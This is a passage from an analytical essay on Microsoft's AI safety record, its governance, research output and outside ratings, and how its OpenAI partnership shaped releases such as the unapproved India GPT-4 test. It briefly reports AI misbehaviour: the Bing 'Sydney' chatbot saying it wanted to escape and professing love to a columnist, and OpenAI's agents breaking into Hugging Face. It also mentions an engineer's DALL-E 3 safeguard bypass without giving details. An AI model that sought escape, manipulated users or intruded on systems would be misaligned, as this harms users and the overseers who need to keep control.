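| Say over releases | Advice, with executives deciding | No clearly independent body that can halt a release | An advisory group that leaders can overrule |

The three look most alike in the last row of the table. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also reports that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

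At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on releasing the company's own most capable models, after receiving a written case for release. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. OpenAI's models also go to the joint Deployment Safety Board. The safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked more closely than MSR AI with the teams building frontier models, but this did not give them a veto.

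### Counting papers

Strauss and colleagues offer the broadest count of the companies' research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Their company totals cover all generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety:

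| Company | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, including Google | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |

The numbers use fractional authorship, which gives each institution a share of a paper equal to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This stops a company from getting full credit for a large collaboration, but it treats every author's contribution as equal.

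The tables give only combined totals for safety research. After the same adjustment, 255 of the five companies' 1,527 papers were on safety, about one in six, compared with about one in eight at the universities. Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more safety citations than any of the universities. They do not include Microsoft in that group, so its research seems to have had less influence on the field, at least as measured by citations.

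The count has serious gaps as a measure of MSR AI. It starts in 2020, so it misses the lab's first two years, the blind-spots paper and the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction. It relies on search terms such as "language model" and "transformer", none of which appears in the title or abstract of the 2022 side-effects paper. It also covers all of Microsoft.

The researchers also treated OpenAI unevenly. They added material from its website, including blog posts, but did not do the same for Microsoft. However, they appear to have missed OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters. They also used an OpenAI model to sort the papers by subject, using only titles and abstracts. The gap in citations between Microsoft and Google is too large for most of these problems to explain, but small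 differences mean little.

### Ratings by outsiders

Outside raters have mostly judged companies' written policies, and Microsoft does poorly, though not much worse than DeepMind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for severe risks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Microsoft 18%, which was also the median for the 12 companies.

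Microsoft's weakest area was identifying risks, where it scored 7% and tied for last place. On governance it scored 25%, about twice DeepMind's 12%. Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised, so a company with good safety practices but a vague policy would score badly. They also finished before Microsoft's 2026 revision. That revision describes open-ended testing and other ways of looking for new risks, an area where nearly every company had scored close to zero.

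Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs a scorecard called AI Lab Watch, was harsher. In July 2025 he gave Microsoft 0% for sharing information about risks, against 32% for OpenAI and 13% for DeepMind. On planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities, DeepMind got 26%, Microsoft 1% and OpenAI 0%. OpenAI's 0% suggests that a well-known safety team did little to raise a company's planning score.

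The best-known rating, the AI Safety Index, does not include Microsoft. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies and gave few marks above a C (Kulp, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025). The July 2026 edition graded nine. OpenAI came second with 2.28 and Google DeepMind third with 2.01, on a scale where 2 is a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers gave their lowest grades for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole, and the Future of Life Institute lists no grade above D+ for it.

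The institute does not explain why the index leaves out Microsoft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Microsoft among 12 companies with a published policy, and the index includes several companies without one, so the lack of a policy can't be the reason. The most likely reason is that the index covers companies known for their own leading models. Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's, and until October 2025 its contract limited what it could build itself. If so, the index's selection criterion excludes a company that gives a very large number of users access to some of the most capable models.

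### What the three publish now

The three companies' agendas have moved closer together. Strauss and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2024 tests of whether models could persuade people, carry out cyberattacks or spread copies of themselves. They also cite OpenAI's 2024 work on training models to reason about safety rules before answering, and Microsoft's 2025 account of attacking 100 of its own generative AI products to find their weaknesses. By 2025, all three companies were testing language models for misuse and failure, though only Microsoft's report was mainly about finished products.

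By 2026 Google DeepMind had added misalignment, manipulation and the use of models inside the company to its safety framework, and OpenAI was regularly reporting how it disrupted malicious uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index credited the industry with research on models' inner workings and on monitoring their written reasoning. Its reviewers doubted that such methods were enough, because detecting a dangerous tendency does not prevent it.

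Microsoft's newer tools for testing agents fit the same trend. The company's framework sets out four levels of risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but none yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test models for those two risks before release and how much risk to accept. It has also agreed to work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. The chatbot research follows naturally from Microsoft's older research on users.

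### Neglect or a different choice of problem

Microsoft as a company largely deserves the charge that it neglected the risks of highly capable systems. It published no policy for such risks until February 2025, and a year later it still had no threshold for loss of control. Kamar, Horvitz and their colleagues deserve the charge less, because they were studying agents with faulty models of the world in 2018, when few companies had anyone working on the problem. But they tested their ideas on small simulations, and their published methods did not address the hardest cases, which were deceptive agents and catastrophic harms.

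Microsoft's defenders can reply that its researchers studied harms already reaching ordinary users. There is good evidence that the industry gave these harms too little attention. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of generative AI papers from five companies dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Microsoft was one of the five, so this evidence doesn't show that it was an exception. DeepMind also studied the social effects of deployed systems, and OpenAI published early work on misuse. Microsoft was unusually good at running careful experiments on whether people could use an AI system's advice, and at turning some of the findings into rules.

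A dedicated safety team might not have served Microsoft better. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences while at DeepMind, said that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

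The problem extended beyond that team. In October 2026, Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

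## Did the OpenAI partnership shape Microsoft's position on safety?

Microsoft has kept selling OpenAI's models throughout these disputes. In September 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft had just launched GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, on Foundry, its platform for developers. Critics think this business has affected Microsoft's conduct on safety, but their claims differ.

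Former members of a Microsoft ethics team and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, say Microsoft was in too much of a hurry to get OpenAI's models to customers. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, and some outside academics object to what people at Microsoft said or were free to say. A third criticism, that the partnership narrowed what Microsoft studied, has no well-known proponent, though remarks by Nadella and Suleyman give it some support.

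### Pressure to release

The most direct evidence of haste is a recording from 2022. Microsoft then had an ethics and society team within its AI organisation, separate from Aether and the Office of Responsible AI. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company.

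Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes audio of a meeting held after the cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to move OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. He said this pressure was the reason for moving people out of the team. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same".

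Executives rarely give this reason so plainly, at the time, to the people it affects. The recording is weaker evidence of why the team was eliminated. Microsoft cut the remaining jobs on 6 March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company, and Platformer does not report that anyone mentioned OpenAI on that day's call.

Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for its AI principles. Montgomery had also told the team that its work was moving into the product groups. That may be true, but an ethics specialist in a product group works for managers with a launch date to meet.

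In one of its last projects, the team warned in 2022 that Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E, could imitate an artist's work from a prompt containing little more than the artist's name. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace to sell the work of artists whose names people searched for. Employees say that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its first test countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

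The Bing chatbot followed in February 2023, at first for a limited set of users. Within weeks it told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft responded by limiting the chatbot's replies, according to Dixit's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023). That June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft beforehand about the risks of basing a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (Business Standard, 2023) described the warning as being about the model's inconsistencies.

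If that report is right, Microsoft was not simply following OpenAI's lead. The partnership gave it a model worth releasing quickly, but its motive for hurrying was competition with Google. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. OpenAI's advice may also have been self-interested, since ChatGPT was competing with Bing for the same users.

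Yusuf Mehdi, who headed Microsoft's consumer marketing, defended the approach at the time, telling Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark critically. Some failures do appear only when real users try a system, but that better supports a small test whose participants know what they are using than the test Microsoft had already run in India.

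### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times*, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

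Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and Microsoft at first denied it. Frank Shaw, a company spokesman, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cited the denial as a reason to be unimpressed, because this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

A later version of the *Times* article, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says that Shaw "initially denied" the claims. In a second statement to the newspaper, he acknowledged that Bing had run a small test with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had approved it only afterwards. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates Microsoft's confirmation to April 2026, but the revised *Times* article shows that Microsoft had changed its account almost two years earlier.

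The *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Some staff probably knew and the directors did not.

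It is unclear whether the test harmed anyone. Fortune found that people in India had encountered the Sydney chatbot months before the public launch, but some or all of the strange behaviour they complained about may have come from models older than GPT-4. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, built on earlier models, that it had been testing in India since late 2020.

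Even so, Microsoft had a chance to learn how such a chatbot could go wrong, and it told the public nothing about what it learned. Semafor pointed out that this fell short of transparency, one of Microsoft's AI principles, but also called the company a historical leader in AI ethics.

The test is strong evidence that Microsoft put speed ahead of an agreed safety check. It also weakens the claim that OpenAI controlled Microsoft's decisions, because the joint board couldn't prevent the test and, by Kokotajlo's account, couldn't do anything about it later.

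### Testimony from the Musk trial

The trial in May 2026 added less about India than might be expected. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised the complaint about the GPT-4 test with David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. According to Business Insider, Schizer said it would be "a big problem" if a chief executive withheld such information from the board. But Schizer was a paid expert on non-profit governance, and according to the Piedmont Exedra, Molo had asked him to assume facts that Molo still had to prove, so his answer isn't evidence of what happened.

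The testimony also suggests that OpenAI's leader, Sam Altman, could be casual about safety reviews. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need one. If she was right, the arrangement had a weakness beyond Microsoft's conduct in India.

Nadella's testimony about November 2023 reveals more about Microsoft's priorities. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, citing concerns about safety protocols and what it called a pattern of lying. California Insider reports that Nadella was not convinced by the board's explanation and thought jealousy or miscommunication might be behind the dismissal. He feared that OpenAI's staff would leave en masse, so he had Microsoft's lawyers draw up papers for a new company to house them.

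After that, Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible new directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella said the board could have ignored him. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

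Microsoft's AI products depended on OpenAI's staff staying together, so the company had a strong reason to want the crisis to end, whether or not the safety concerns had merit. This testimony does not show that Nadella wanted weaker oversight.

### What Microsoft's people said

Much of the argument about what Microsoft's researchers said concerns "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper of more than 150 pages on GPT-4. Fourteen Microsoft researchers, including Horvitz and Kamar, published it in March 2023. OpenAI had given them access to GPT-4 while still developing it. They gave the model unusual tasks that it was unlikely to have memorised, such as writing code to draw a unicorn, and concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

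Outsiders could not check this properly. The public version of GPT-4 was different because OpenAI had trained it further for safety. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, so a task that looked new might have closely matched something in it. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that large companies were using the form of a research paper for public relations. The researchers had conceded that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

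The complaint about checking is fair, but the charge of promotion is only partly convincing. The paper also described GPT-4's failures at planning ahead, its invented facts and its potential use for misinformation and manipulation. Its headline claim was a little awkward for Microsoft because of the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI, although the researchers' opinion had no force under that clause. The partnership clearly affected which model the researchers studied and who could repeat their work, but it is much harder to say whether it affected their conclusions.

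Jones's case is more troubling. In December 2023 Jones, a software engineering manager, found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. After hearing nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general that Microsoft's legal department had demanded, through his manager, that he delete the post. He deleted it, and said he never got the explanation his manager had promised.

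Microsoft replied that it had recommended internal reporting channels so it could test his findings before he made them public, and that a senior product leader had passed his concerns to OpenAI. OpenAI said the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Technology companies often ask people to withhold details of a flaw until it is fixed, so the request alone doesn't prove that Microsoft was protecting its partner. But a call to withdraw a product doesn't tell people how to abuse it, and Microsoft didn't explain in its reply why the whole letter had to be removed.

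Jones kept speaking out while he worked at Microsoft. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexualised images from Copilot Designer, Microsoft's tool built on DALL-E 3. Microsoft then blocked some of the prompts he had identified. The company did not silence him for long, but a more timid engineer might have stopped after the call from its legal department.

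Horvitz is the main counter-example. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was among the companies lobbying for it. Horvitz publicly criticised the push against regulation, telling a meeting of AI researchers that guidance and rules could help the field advance faster. The Senate dropped the ban a few days later.

Horvitz's remarks show that a senior scientist could contradict Microsoft's reported position. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, because he was discussing legislation and not the safety of a partner's product. He was also Microsoft's chief scientific officer, with decades of standing at the company, while Jones had neither his rank nor his reputation.

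By late 2026, while Microsoft was still selling OpenAI's models, its leaders were saying similar things. *Microsoft CEO Urges 'Emergency Brake' For AI Research* (Ghosh, 2026) reported that Smith had called for mandatory safety rules and independent assessments, complaining that AI has fewer required safeguards than milk or washing machines.

Microsoft's worst statement on safety was probably Shaw's denial of the India test. It was false, it concerned a partner's model, and it made an accurate whistleblower look unreliable. Shaw may have had bad information, and there is no public evidence that he knew the denial was false.

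### What Microsoft studied

The publication dates are evidence against the claim that the partnership set the research agenda. Kamar, Horvitz and their colleagues were studying overconfident classifiers in 2017 and the blind spots of agents in 2018. The Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction came out in spring 2019, before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI that July. Work on side effects and overreliance continued afterwards, and the publication list shows no obvious change around the time of the investment.

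The partnership may still have had a subtler effect on Microsoft's position. If Microsoft had been building its own frontier models, it might have added alignment research as they grew more powerful. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and taking on "a massive dependency". A company that relies on a supplier to build frontier models may well leave much of the work on controlling them to that supplier too. The scarcity of computing power also made large experiments harder.

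But nothing in the public accounts of the contract suggests that it restricted safety research. Microsoft had early access to GPT-4 and enough expertise to write a very long paper on its abilities, and Aether's researchers studied the model before release. Microsoft's researchers could have put more of that effort into studying whether such a model would deceive its users or resist correction. The contract may explain why Microsoft did not train a rival to GPT-4, but it hardly justifies neglecting those questions about GPT-4 itself.

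If the contract had been holding Microsoft back, its position should have changed once the companies loosened the terms in October 2025, and in some ways it did. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team the following month, and on 14 September 2026 his division published a 15,000-word draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) summarizes the draft as the idea that people matter more than AI.

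Under the code, developers should not build models that escape human control or deceive users, and a model should abandon a task that it can complete only by breaking the rules. Another rule supplied the headline of Hindustan Times' *'Never resist correction, shutdown'* (2026). Microsoft also says it will accept less generality, autonomy or capability for the sake of safety. Claims Journal judged that the code goes further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's equivalents in a few areas, including its ban on presenting AI as humanlike and its rejection of any resistance to human control.

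These are the concerns of alignment research, and they were largely absent from Microsoft's rules in 2022. Still, this is weak evidence that the contract had suppressed them. The code came from Microsoft AI, not Microsoft Research. A division that trains its own large models needs rules for their behaviour, so the new freedom could have led to the code without anyone changing their mind about safety.

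Outside pressure can also explain much of the shift. The code had been in development for months, but it appeared as leading AI companies were pledging to slow down after a series of security incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the shift also began too early for the new terms to be the cause, since Microsoft published its first policy on severe risks in February 2025, eight months before the contract changed.

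Suleyman's statements shifted along with the industry's. When the code came out, he said "There's no flat stop here" and added that Microsoft had to keep developing with more care. On 30 November he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that in such a case developers should stop entirely. The two positions are compatible if he expects alignment to succeed, but the later one is firmer. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders were also proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and that Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on AI's risks the same day.

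A better test would compare what Microsoft Research published on alignment before and after October 2025, allowing for the growth of the field. No such comparison seems to exist. The code is still a draft, which Microsoft AI opened to public comment in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). It will not guide the division's models until 2027, so Microsoft AI has not yet had to choose between following it and meeting a launch date.
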